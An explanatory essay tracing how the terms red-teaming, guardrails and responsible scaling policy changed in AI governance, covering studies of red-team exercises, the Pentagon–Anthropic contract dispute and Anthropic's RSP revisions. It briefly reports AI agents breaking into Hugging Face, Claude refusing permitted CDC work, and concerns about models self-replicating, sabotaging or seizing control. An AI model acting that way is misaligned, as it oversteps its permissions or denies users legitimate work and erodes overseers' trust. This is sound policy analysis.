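The term "red-teaming" broadened roughly as "bullying" did in psychology. People extended it to new harms, such as biased answers, and dropped a condition that had once been essential. The broader meaning made red-teaming easier to agree on. In a survey that Feffer and colleagues cite, 98% of respondents agreed that laboratories trying to build artificial general intelligence should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models, but they could have had very different tests in mind.

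The order also created duties based on the term. It gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines, and it told the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report their red-team results to the government. Until the guidelines were ready, the reports had to include the results of any tests on four subjects: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself. Discrimination was in the definition but not on this list. This passage required companies to report tests they had conducted, but did not require them to conduct any. As with "systemic risk" in the EU, the definition covered more harms than the duties that depended on it.

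President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). Another order that month (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one, and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered American "AI dominance". The definition remained in NIST's glossary after the reporting duty for which the government had adopted it ended.

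### Six cases and the charge of theatre

While the order was still in force, Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined what organisations had done under the name of red-teaming. They found six exercises with public reports: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on its language model Gopher, Anthropic's on two versions of Claude, and the DEF CON event.

The six exercises had little in common. Some organisations chose experts in fields such as law or national security, some used crowds, and some had language models attack other language models. Two exercises lasted six or seven months, whereas a visitor to DEF CON could complete only one task of less than an hour. A few testers investigated a specific danger, but more often they looked for anything "harmful". Some of Microsoft's early work on Bing Chat was an open-ended look at what the underlying model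 could do, with little attempt to stress it.

Organisations published examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases, and none disclosed the full cost. They often did not report what they had done about the problems, such as adding filters, so outsiders could not tell whether the remedies worked. None of the exercises led an organisation to withhold a model.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that offering red-teaming as the answer to every regulatory concern "verges on security theater", a display of protection that mostly reassures people. They criticize how companies and officials use the word in public. They accept that companies may test effectively in private, and found that all six exercises had exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

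The absence of cancelled releases is weaker evidence than it appears, because a developer that finds a fault can fix it and release the model anyway. But Feffer and colleagues also give grounds for suspicion, since a company's own staff may hesitate to recommend blocking its product, and outsiders who would recommend it usually have no power to block it. The published record is too thin to show which explanation fits the six cases. All of them date from 2023 or earlier, so they are evidence of how the practice began, not of how laboratories test models now.

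The group also classified 104 research papers on red-teaming and related methods. Sixty-nine dealt with what it calls dissentive risks, such as hate speech, where people disagree about what counts as harm. Only 19 dealt with consentive risks, such as leaks of private information, which the group thinks are unacceptable in any context. Another 14 covered both kinds and two covered neither. Feffer and colleagues consider this a misuse of effort, partly because attempts to suppress disputed content have made models refuse harmless requests. The count is informative, but it does not quite support that conclusion, because people can disagree about where hate speech begins and still agree that the worst of it does serious damage. The group's dissentive category also includes instructions for building a bomb.

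### A narrower object and a wider method

Majumdar and colleagues object, more fundamentally, that AI companies mostly use red-teaming to find faults in finished models. They regard it as an exercise in critical thinking that should begin before anyone builds anything. They propose red-teaming at seven stages, from the first idea for a system to its retirement. At the first stage, a team would ask whether the problem needs AI and who could be harmed if the system worked as planned.

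Suppose a welfare office wants to use a chatbot to handle claims. Testers who are given only the finished chatbot may find that it insults applicants or invents rules. They are unlikely to ask whether claimants will give up when they can't reach a person, or whether the office has any way to correct a wrong decision. Those problems come from how the office uses the chatbot, so better answers would not remove them.

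This argument for wider testing is good, but it simplifies the history. Questioning a plan's assumptions was only one thing red teams did. Players in war games and evaluators at the National Security Agency imitated opponents, and the Army school that taught officers to challenge plans opened decades after the phrase came into use. NIST's security definition also covers attacks rather than challenges to assumptions. Computer security had therefore narrowed the practice well before AI companies adopted the term.

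AI developers shifted the focus of red-teaming from organisations to models, a narrowing that Majumdar and colleagues describe. They and the Biden administration also expanded the term to cover many more harms and methods, which is why the Center for Cybersecurity Policy found the new meaning too broad. These changes drew more attention to bias and abusive language and less to the decision to build or deploy a system.

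### Who decides what counts as harm, and who does the work

A red-teamer needs some idea of what a bad answer looks like. According to Gillespie and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, companies readily admit that their models will produce harmful content but seldom explain how they decide what is harmful. When OpenAI starts with a hypothesis about the riskiest areas, its staff or advisers have already judged whose problems matter. The word "vulnerability" makes this judgement easy to miss, because it suggests a technical defect that any competent tester would recognise.

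They compare this with the early years of social media, when platforms relied on their own engineers to identify harmful posts. One informal rule was "Feel bad? Take it down". Those engineers often underestimated harms to women and racial and sexual minorities, and AI companies may repeat the mistake if they recruit the same way. OpenAI consulted more than 50 outside experts on GPT-4, but most had backgrounds in cybersecurity or in trust and safety.

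The word "red-teaming" can also hide the people who do the work. Gillespie and colleagues observe that it names an activity without naming a worker. They include salaried specialists, volunteers, experts whom companies reward with credits or prestige, and contractors, often overseas. Some of these workers spend their days getting chatbots to produce violent or hateful material and, like content moderators, reading it, which may harm them. Employees may be unable to refuse an assignment or speak publicly about what they find.

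Their essay draws on their earlier research on content moderation and similar work. They state that they did no new empirical study and used no inside information from Microsoft. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, provide some of the missing evidence. They interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. Those at outsourcing firms described imitating hackers to find security flaws. Some at technology companies described evaluating how systems and users reacted, and a risk-management expert compared the job to content moderation.

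Most of this testing happened shortly before release, when it was too late to change the product's basic design. Few interviewees used research on the people who would be affected. When Ren and colleagues asked whom they were protecting, one said teenagers and another said "only consumers" of the company's shopping platform. One interviewee's team divided a list of keywords among its four members, and their discussions never went beyond the list.

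Managers could be an obstacle too. "They want the blue team to win," one outsourced tester said. The tester's team had got a system to generate false reports of a weather disaster. The managers at first thought the material might attract customers on social media, but later they were furious and ordered the team to stop.

These interviews show that the problems exist, but not how common they are. More than half of the interviewees had under a year's experience, and Ren and colleagues found some of them through other participants. Still, they reached two of the same conclusions as the American critics from different evidence: that people mean different things by "red-teaming", and that the organisation that pays for a test influences what the testers look for.

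### The case for treating it as security work

Three members of the Carnegie Mellon group that had warned of security theatre later co-wrote a defence of AI red-teaming. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that the practice is a legitimate branch of security red-teaming and should adopt its discipline. Security teams agree on rules of engagement, specify which attacker they are imitating and have established procedures for disclosing what they find. AI teams often lack all of these.

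Sinha and colleagues' main argument is that attackers do not care whether a weakness lies in a model or in the software around it, although specialists currently do. They draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on security red teams. None of the security papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported the usual preparatory stages of a security exercise, such as scanning a system for weaknesses. A chatbot connected to a company's email could pass both kinds of test and still be vulnerable where it connects to the email system.

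Other researchers answer that AI is fundamentally different and needs its own institutions. A programmer can often correct a conventional security flaw with a small change to the code, but some weaknesses in AI models have had no known fix for a decade. Sinha and colleagues reply that security specialists also live with flaws they cannot repair, including one in the design of modern processors, and that they adapted to the internet and cloud computing without starting over. Their argument is persuasive for theft, sabotage and misuse, which involve an actual attacker.

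The security approach to red-teaming is less persuasive for harms that involve no attacker. Security teams mainly protect the organisation that hires them, but a biased hiring program may suit its owner while harming applicants. Sinha and colleagues include such social harms, but they recommend consulting psychologists or sociologists only if the goals of the exercise cover these harms, and the client would normally set those goals.

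The framework also fits awkwardly when the model is the adversary. Sinha and colleagues compare this to the threat from a disloyal employee, which security teams know how to model. But they wrote in 2025, the year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, that misaligned systems appeared to pose very little risk.

### What the law requires in 2026

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies to conduct and document "adversarial testing", such as red-teaming, of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Unlike the American order, the Act requires the tests themselves and specifies that they be adversarial, although it does not define red-teaming. The Code of Practice lists red-teaming as one way to evaluate a model, alongside benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

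Companies that follow the Code report their methods and results to the European Commission's AI Office, but they do not have to publish the full report. Regulators can therefore see more than Feffer and colleagues could, but the public may not. Mandatory reporting also has a drawback. Security specialists have long insisted that red-teaming "is not an audit", because people who think they are being audited share less about their weaknesses.

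A legal duty to test is also unclear if the test itself is not clearly defined. The specifications that Gekker and colleagues called for in 2026 did not yet exist, so a buyer could not assume that two red-teaming suppliers offered the same service. The Code says more clearly what to test for, but its four compulsory risks do not include bias against a group, which was worth 50 points at DEF CON.

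## Guardrails: one word for software filters and for law

When red-teamers get a chatbot to write something harmful, its developer can retrain the model or put a filter around it. Engineers call such filters guardrails. Politicians use the same word for almost any limit on AI, including Acts of Congress, so a senator and a software company can both call for guardrails but want different things.

### How the word reached AI

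It is unclear who first compared limits on AI to a roadside barrier. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) cites scholars who were applying the word "guardrails" to other kinds of regulation by 2020. Davies Meyer's *Guardrails AI*, a marketing glossary, traces the term to software engineering.

"Guardrails" became a product name in 2023. That year the chipmaker NVIDIA released software called NeMo Guardrails, and Davies Meyer dates the Guardrails AI library, ready-made code for checking what language models write, to the same year. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader of the US Senate, also called for "government-imposed guardrails" in 2023, as Coglianese and Crum record. AI companies did not coin the word in its general sense of limits, but these dates are too close together to tell whether politicians borrowed it from software or both groups took up an existing figure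 of speech.

Schumer's phrase "government-imposed" suggests that his listeners might otherwise have thought of limits that companies impose on themselves. The consultancy McKinsey explained "guardrails" that way in 2024, in a passage that Coglianese and Crum quote. After mentioning highway barriers, McKinsey described systems that keep a company's AI tools in line with its own standards, policies and values.

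### What a software guardrail does

According to Großmann, modern software guardrails inspect users' prompts, the model's answers and, where the model can act on other systems, its actions. The software compares each of these with written rules, such as a list of permitted topics, or passes it to a classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories such as "abusive" and "harmless". If something fails the check, the software can block it, substitute a standard reply or refer it to a person. Unlike alignment training, guardrails don't change the model itself.

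Suppose a bank offers a chatbot that answers questions about accounts. A customer asks it how to vote, and a filter flags the question as unrelated to banking. Another customer provokes it into swearing, and a filter on its answers blocks the reply before anyone sees it. The bank could also add a rule that holds transfers above a certain amount until an employee approves them. *Guardrails in AI*, a software vendor's glossary entry, describes banks using guardrails to restrict financial advice and protect clients' information. For customer-service chatbots, it also mentions "brand safety", which protects the company more than the customer.

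Suppose the chatbot tells a customer that closing an account early is free when it costs £200. The answer is on topic and inoffensive, so these filters let it through. The bank could add another filter that compares every fee with its price list. But managers, regulators and courts, rather than a filter, have to decide whether the bank or its software supplier should compensate the customer, and whether the bank should be using a chatbot for this work at all.

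Filters also miss some of what they are supposed to catch. In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski recommend filters for obviously bad outputs, but not as a complete strategy for managing risk. All three work for a vendor, Luminos.AI, and so have a commercial interest in the subject, but the bank example supports their view.

The name may make the software seem more dependable than it is. Staff at the digital agency dxw debated this in 2026, and its *Do we need to stop talking about ‘AI guardrails’?* (2026) sets out the case for dropping the word because it could give clients a false sense of security. A steel barrier is fairly predictable, and after a crash anyone can usually see where it gave way. But a customer who relied on the wrong fee may not find out for months, and the bank may never hear about it.

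### What politicians and executives mean

Techopedia's *What is an AI Guardrail?* uses "guardrail" for technical controls, policies and laws. The technical controls it describes range from watermarks on AI-generated content to ways for users to report errors. By this definition, a company that adds a reporting button and a legislature that passes a statute have both created guardrails.

AI companies disagree about who should provide guardrails. IBM's *What are AI guardrails?* says they offer "the balance between speed and safety" and help a business meet its goals and legal obligations. Imbue, which also develops AI, uses the word for laws and industry norms. Its *Towards guardrails, not guidelines* calls for these because AI systems are "too important to leave to their creators".

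American lawmakers usually use "guardrails" to mean legislation. Two Democratic senators used the word in 2026 while proposing new laws. In March, Adam Schiff spoke of an "urgent need for guardrails" on the military's use of AI, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). In June, Kirsten Gillibrand complained that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place", according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026).

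Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was on the other side of that debate and also used the word. He thought that existing law was enough and that AI companies should not add restrictions of their own. "We want guardrails," he said that February, in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to ‘cross the Rubicon’*. "We need the guardrails tuned for military applications." He seems to have meant product settings, which the supplier should adjust to permit whatever its customer may legally do.

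### What the metaphor assumes

A guardrail protects people from a danger at the edge of a road that somebody has already chosen, and it lets traffic keep moving. If lawmakers think about AI in this way, they may ask how an organisation can use a system safely without asking whether it should use one.

Some harms do not fit this picture. Amazon once tested a hiring program that recommended men disproportionately because it had learned from past applications, which came mostly from men. The program was sorting applicants as it had been trained to, so it had not veered off course. Amazon abandoned it, which is equivalent to taking the vehicle off the road.

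Coglianese and Crum, who describe the Amazon case, object to the metaphor for another reason. They think of a guardrail as a fixed rule, and argue that AI is too varied and changes too fast for regulators to know where to put one. For example, a law might forbid developers to use data about race, but a model could still discriminate by using postcodes that correlate with race. The rule could even make matters worse by preventing developers from checking for discrimination. AI also needs continual supervision, unlike a steel barrier, which works without anyone attending to it.

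They would replace guardrails with "leashes", meaning management-based regulation that requires a company to keep identifying and controlling the risks of its own systems but lets it choose how. A dog on a leash can explore while a person holds the other end. This is a good alternative to rigid rules, and they accept that fixed tests still make sense for narrow products such as a car's automatic brakes. But the company itself would hold the leash, so the proposal will appeal less to anyone who doubts that companies want to restrain their products. The proposal also assumes that the systems will be deployed.

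The literature review *AI is Like…* argues that metaphors can affect which policies people consider, but some evidence suggests that the guardrail metaphor does not limit them much. Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act on 17 March 2026, according to MeriTalk. According to the Office of Sen. Elissa Slotkin's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use*, the bill would bar the Pentagon from killing with autonomous weapons unless a human authorises it, spying on Americans with AI, or letting AI launch a nuclear weapon. These are prohibitions, and Coglianese and Crum themselves remark that a complete ban is more like a roadblock than a guardrail.

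### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Slotkin's bill followed a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic that news reports often described as a fight over guardrails. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In early March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, which excludes a supplier from national security systems.

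Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes Anthropic as having refused to "remove guardrails" against these two uses, which a reader could easily take to mean a software filter that the company would not switch off. That reading is partly right, because Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported during the dispute that Anthropic had written the limits into its contracts and also built safeguards into its models.

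Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later distinguished the possible meanings of "guardrails" in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The commercial version of Claude has three kinds of protection: alignment training, software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that customers agree to follow. The version for national security customers has only a limited monitor that scores prompts for risk. It cannot affect what the model does, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The usage policy for the Pentagon was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

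Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mostly used other words for the two restrictions. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called them "safeguards" and "exceptions". He reserved "guardrails" for what autonomous weapons would need before anyone could use them safely, which he said "don't exist today". In an essay that January, which the district court quotes, he had also called for guardrails against democratic governments abusing AI. In both places he meant something much broader than a clause in one company's contract.

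OpenAI used the word differently again when it announced its own deal with the Pentagon on 28 February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* claims "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments", counting both contract terms and the company's safety systems. In an internal memo that reached the press, Amodei reportedly dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". The number of guardrails is a poor guide to which agreement restrains the Pentagon more, because one clear prohibition may matter more than several filters.

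The Pentagon saw guardrails as part of the product, and after the talks failed its officials began to describe them as a danger. Michael cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights" (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At a hearing in July, government lawyers argued that Anthropic could build its policy views into future models as guardrails without disclosing them. Their main example, according to Parloff's *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), was that Claude had refused to do permitted work for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency. The lawyers feared a similar refusal during a military operation. Judge Lin pointed out that the agency had been using the commercial model, which had restrictions that the national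 security version lacked.

The government was therefore afraid of software guardrails, but the guardrails Anthropic had refused to give up were contract clauses, which cannot make a model stop working during a battle.

A serious argument nevertheless connects the two. A company that cares enough about a restriction to lose a large customer over it might also train the restriction into its next model. In September, the appeals court in Washington accepted reasoning of this sort when it upheld one of Hegseth's two designations by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority noted that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions forever.

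There was little evidence that Anthropic would do this secretly. The district court found that the company could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and that the Pentagon and outside cloud providers tested each new model before use. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. According to Parloff, Anthropic's lawyer also argued that a real saboteur would have promised the Pentagon anything it wanted and then gone ahead with the sabotage.

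Judge Lin had struck down the other designation in August. The two courts were applying different laws, which define "supply chain risk" differently. The law before Judge Lin refers to an "adversary" who may sabotage a system, while the law before the appeals court covers manipulation by "any person", which the majority read as requiring no bad motive. In October Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, according to Morse (2026) in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*.

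The negotiators themselves probably understood what guardrails meant, since they exchanged draft contract language for three months, but they disagreed about who should set the limits. A Pentagon spokesman said that the military had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to DW. Michael objected to a company making policy beyond what Congress had passed, which he called "not democratic" in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*. Amodei replied that the law had not kept up with the technology. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and a promise to obey the law would not prevent it from using AI to assemble these into a picture of anyone's life.

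### Does the word make limits easier to accept?

The best defence of the word "guardrails" is that it lets people who would reject "regulation" support limits on AI. A guardrail protects the driver as well as everyone else, while "regulation" suggests an official giving orders. Slotkin's bill offers some support for this defence. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI* reports that she expected the Senate's annual defence bill to include her limits and took this as a sign of agreement between the parties. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel has since approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. But senators of both parties may dislike the idea of a machine launching nuclear weapons, whatever the bill is called.

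Michael said he wanted guardrails while pressing Anthropic to remove the two it had insisted on, which shows that people can agree on the word and still disagree about which limits to keep. But because he argued that Congress should set such limits, he has little ground to object in principle to Slotkin's bill, which would write similar ones into law.

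## Responsible scaling: naming a promise to pause

A responsible scaling policy (RSP) limits the developer itself, unlike the limits in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which applied to a customer. It ties stronger protections to more dangerous model capabilities. "Scaling" here means making models more capable, by training larger ones or giving existing ones better tools. The first RSP included a promise to pause if the protections were not ready in time. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up most of that promise but kept the policy's name.

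### Who named it

ARC Evals, the non-profit that became METR, developed the idea in 2023 with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. A week later ARC Evals published a general explanation, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, which credits Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content and design, and Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on "framing and language". An evaluator and its allies therefore seem to have coined the term, which Anthropic was the first company to adopt.

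ARC Evals meant responsible scaling policies (RSPs) to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. If the tests were accurate, development would stop where dangerous capabilities appeared and continue otherwise, so each side could expect to be proved right. ARC Evals warned that other people might use "responsible scaling" to mean something different. By then, a California state senator and the UK's technology secretary had already discussed responsible scaling in public.

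### How the promise worked

ARC Evals illustrated the mechanism with biological weapons:

1. The developer names a capability that its present protections could not handle. In this case, a model can guide someone who lacks the expertise through the laboratory work for a bioweapon.
2. The developer tests its models for early signs of that capability.
3. If a model has it, the developer needs two safeguards. It must prevent all users, including its own staff, from getting the model's help with a bioweapon. It must also prevent anyone from stealing the model's weights and running it without restrictions.
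4. If the developer cannot prevent misuse, it does not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot prevent theft, it secures the weights as well as it can and develops no more models with such capabilities until its security is good enough.

A company with both safeguards could carry on, which matters because the same knowledge is useful in medicine. But METR suggested that an RSP might promise an indefinite pause for AI that could cause human extinction, or that could hasten that danger by automating AI research.

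Anthropic arranged its safeguards in numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels mostly undefined. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

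ARC Evals allowed for an exception. If a developer believed that its competitors were creating unacceptable risks and that it had exhausted every other way of preventing them, including lobbying hard for regulation, it could in some cases continue scaling. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the exception and that its scaling was no longer safe.

### Objections to the name

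Simeon Campos, who was helping to write AI standards in Europe, thought RSPs were worse than risk management in older industries. American nuclear regulators start from an acceptable level of risk, such as damage to a reactor's core no more than once in 10,000 years, and require designs to meet it. Anthropic's policy started from capabilities instead. It described some dangers as "unlikely" without stating whether this meant one chance in ten or one in a thousand, so nobody could later show that the company had been wrong. Campos also thought the exception for reckless competitors destroyed the commitment, because every AI company believes it is more responsible than its rivals.

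He thought the name made these weaknesses harder to see. "Responsible" suggested to officials that somebody had dealt with the risk, and "scaling" implied that AI systems would pass safety tests nobody had run yet. He argued that "catastrophic scaling" would be a better name if the chance of catastrophe was really about 1%, and suggested "voluntary safety commitments" as a neutral alternative.

There was little evidence for the 1% figure. Campos had asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew for the yearly chance that a model at Anthropic's third level would cause extinction, and their estimates went as high as 5%. Anthropic has applied its ASL-3 protections since May 2025 without a catastrophe, but that is too short a time to tell a 1% risk from a negligible one. His criticism of the method does not depend on the figure, because he was objecting that Anthropic had not produced one.

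Others worried that people would later redefine the term. *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a written dialogue from 2023, opens with one participant admitting to being "a bit paranoid" about people redefining terms for existential risk, as they had with "AI alignment". The participant objected that the name made scaling the default and assumed it could be done responsibly. A commenter on another post compared the name to "responsible fishing policy", which implies that people will go on fishing.

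One participant in the dialogue proposed replacing the name with "Conditional Pause Commitments". A company would state its conditions for stopping and for resuming, and outsiders could criticise both. The other participant liked this name better but noticed that it left out the safeguards, even though the need for a pause depends on them.

These critics were right about what the phrase takes for granted, but it is harder to establish whether it misled anyone. ARC Evals edited its post on 26 October 2023 because readers feared people would think it offered RSPs in place of regulation. The edited version states that voluntary commitments will probably not be enough. The people who had coined the term therefore thought the risk of misunderstanding warranted a response, but their edit doesn't show that any official had misunderstood.

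### Replies to the critics

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft its RSP, replied to the campaign for a pause in *RSPs are pauses done right*. Anyone who wants a temporary pause must have some idea of when it should end. Hubinger advised advocates to write that condition into an RSP, which a company or government could adopt, whereas a general call for a pause did not specify what either should do. He hoped companies would adopt such policies first and governments would then draw on that experience to make them compulsory.

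He also argued that companies would more readily accept strict conditions if these applied only to future models, because they are more willing to sacrifice possible profits than existing ones. This is a shrewd account of why a company might sign, but it also gives a reason to expect the company to reconsider once those models exist and the profits are real.

Hubinger's plan relied on a distinction between two kinds of test. A capability evaluation measures whether a model could do something dangerous if it tried, and he thought careful engineers could make such tests reliable. A safety evaluation tests whether the model would try, and he accepted that nobody yet knew how to do this well. He wanted RSPs to mark explicitly where safety tests were still needed, and to block further scaling of models that might be able to seize control until researchers had developed those tests.

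A commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* replied that the gap looked more like a request for trust. The commenter thought Anthropic did not know how to handle ASL-4 models but wanted permission to keep scaling in the meantime.

Other defenders valued a written policy because, once a company had stated what it would do at each level, outsiders could call the plan inadequate and employees could object when managers did not follow it. ARC Evals expected third parties to compare companies' RSPs and press for better ones, which is easier if everyone recognises them as the same kind of document. The defender in the dialogue conceded that the name was misleading but did not think this mattered much.

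The two participants came closer to the eventual problem when they discussed what sort of document an RSP was. The word "policy" could describe either a forecast of what a company expected to do, which the company should revise whenever its expectations changed, or a binding commitment, where a revision would amount to breaking a promise.

### Rival names

Most companies that wrote similar policies gave them other names. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit*, an otherwise critical post, describes the RSP as a likely catalyst for OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, and for many companies' promises at a 2024 summit in Seoul to write such policies.

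| Name | Who used it | What it emphasises |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible scaling policy | ARC Evals, Anthropic | Continuing to scale, with care |
| Responsible capability scaling | UK government, 2023 | The same, as a practice for all leading developers |
| Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | Readiness for dangers that are on their way |
| Frontier Safety Framework | Google DeepMind | The safety of the most advanced models |
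| Frontier safety policy | METR, as a general term | The subject of the document |
| Conditional pause commitment | Critics of "RSP", 2023 | When a developer would stop |

Of these names, only the critics' mentions stopping. "Preparedness" might even seem to assume that dangerous capabilities will arrive, since people prepare for hurricanes without expecting to prevent them. METR's later term lets it compare companies' policies without calling any of them responsible, which avoids one of the objections to the name METR had helped introduce.

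The frameworks could be compared despite their different names. In December 2025 Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray, Campos and Henry Papadatos scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Campos had criticised RSPs by the same standard two years earlier, so low scores were to be expected. But a company could have reached 52% just by combining the best practices already found in the twelve frameworks, so even the top scorer fell well short of what its competitors had shown to be feasible.

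### From voluntary policy to legal duty

Hubinger's hope that governments would build on company policies partly came true. Anthropic (2026) lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice as examples of governments starting to require frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models, a category whose definition is disputed, to publish a framework. They can be fined for not following it. New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar duty. In the EU, companies that sign the Code must also write a framework, but they need to publish at most a summary.

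These rules incorporated the written framework more fully than the pause. California's law requires a developer to describe its thresholds and protections but does not specify when the developer must stop. The EU's Code is stricter, because signatories agree to go ahead only if they find a model's systemic risks acceptable. But each company proposes what counts as acceptable, a weakness Campos had also found in RSPs.

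The laws also adopted the RSP's choice of risks. Anthropic's policy deals with catastrophes and leaves other harms to its usage policy and its research on social effects. A statute that requires a framework for catastrophic risk gives a developer no reason to include biased hiring or chatbots that encourage dependence in that framework. From the start, "responsible" applied to a small group of extreme dangers, although the word itself does not suggest that limit.

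Anthropic addresses its legal obligations in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. The Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, and the company can change it with board approval.

### Changes before version 3.0

Anthropic had revised the policy several times before 2026, and some revisions changed which dangers would trigger stronger protections. The original version treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as one such trigger. Version 2.0, of October 2024, made this a "checkpoint" that would lead only to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said it no longer thought ASL-3 protections were necessary at the level of ability it had first considered. Version 2.0 also added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

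Version 2.0 also allowed six months between full evaluations instead of three. Anthropic had just missed the old deadline by three days, and it said the short interval had forced its staff to rush. On 14 May 2025, the same month it first activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, which it called a minor revision. The original text had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised.

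Each change had a plausible reason, and Anthropic published all of them. But if a company can revise a standard shortly before having to meet it, its promise is weaker than the word "commitment" suggests.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold for AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". The company replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

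### What version 3.0 replaced

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are much more demanding, and Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry differ most from its own promises when a model could double the pace of AI progress. It recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that no user, including one backed by a powerful state, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Even the developer's chief executive should be unable to get around its rules. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, central records of all its important development work, systematic checks of Claude's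 alignment, and public reports on the results. A company can do all this useful work and still be unable to make the argument Anthropic recommends.

Two new kinds of document support the policy. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out goals that are "not hard commitments", and Anthropic publicly grades its progress toward them. Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report, which describes the dangers of its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify those dangers. Outside experts must review some of these reports, with access to nearly everything the public version omits.

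An appendix still includes a duty to delay, but that duty depends on competitors. In the appendix, "highly capable" describes a model that could bring about two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year.

| Situation | Does Anthropic promise to delay? |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon follow | Yes, until it can show that the risk is contained or it loses its lead |
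| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can show that the risk is contained | Yes, until its protections are as good as theirs |
| A competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could afford | Not necessarily, but it will try to match it |
| A close competitor has weak protections | No |

No promise applies to the last situation because the appendix does not cover it. It is also the situation people most often describe when they talk about a race.

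### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that AI was advancing too fast for one-sided promises to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports.

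Anthropic also cites its experience with the thresholds, which turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and better models had appeared by the time such studies ended. At least for biology, this counts against Hubinger's belief that engineers could make capability evaluations reliable.

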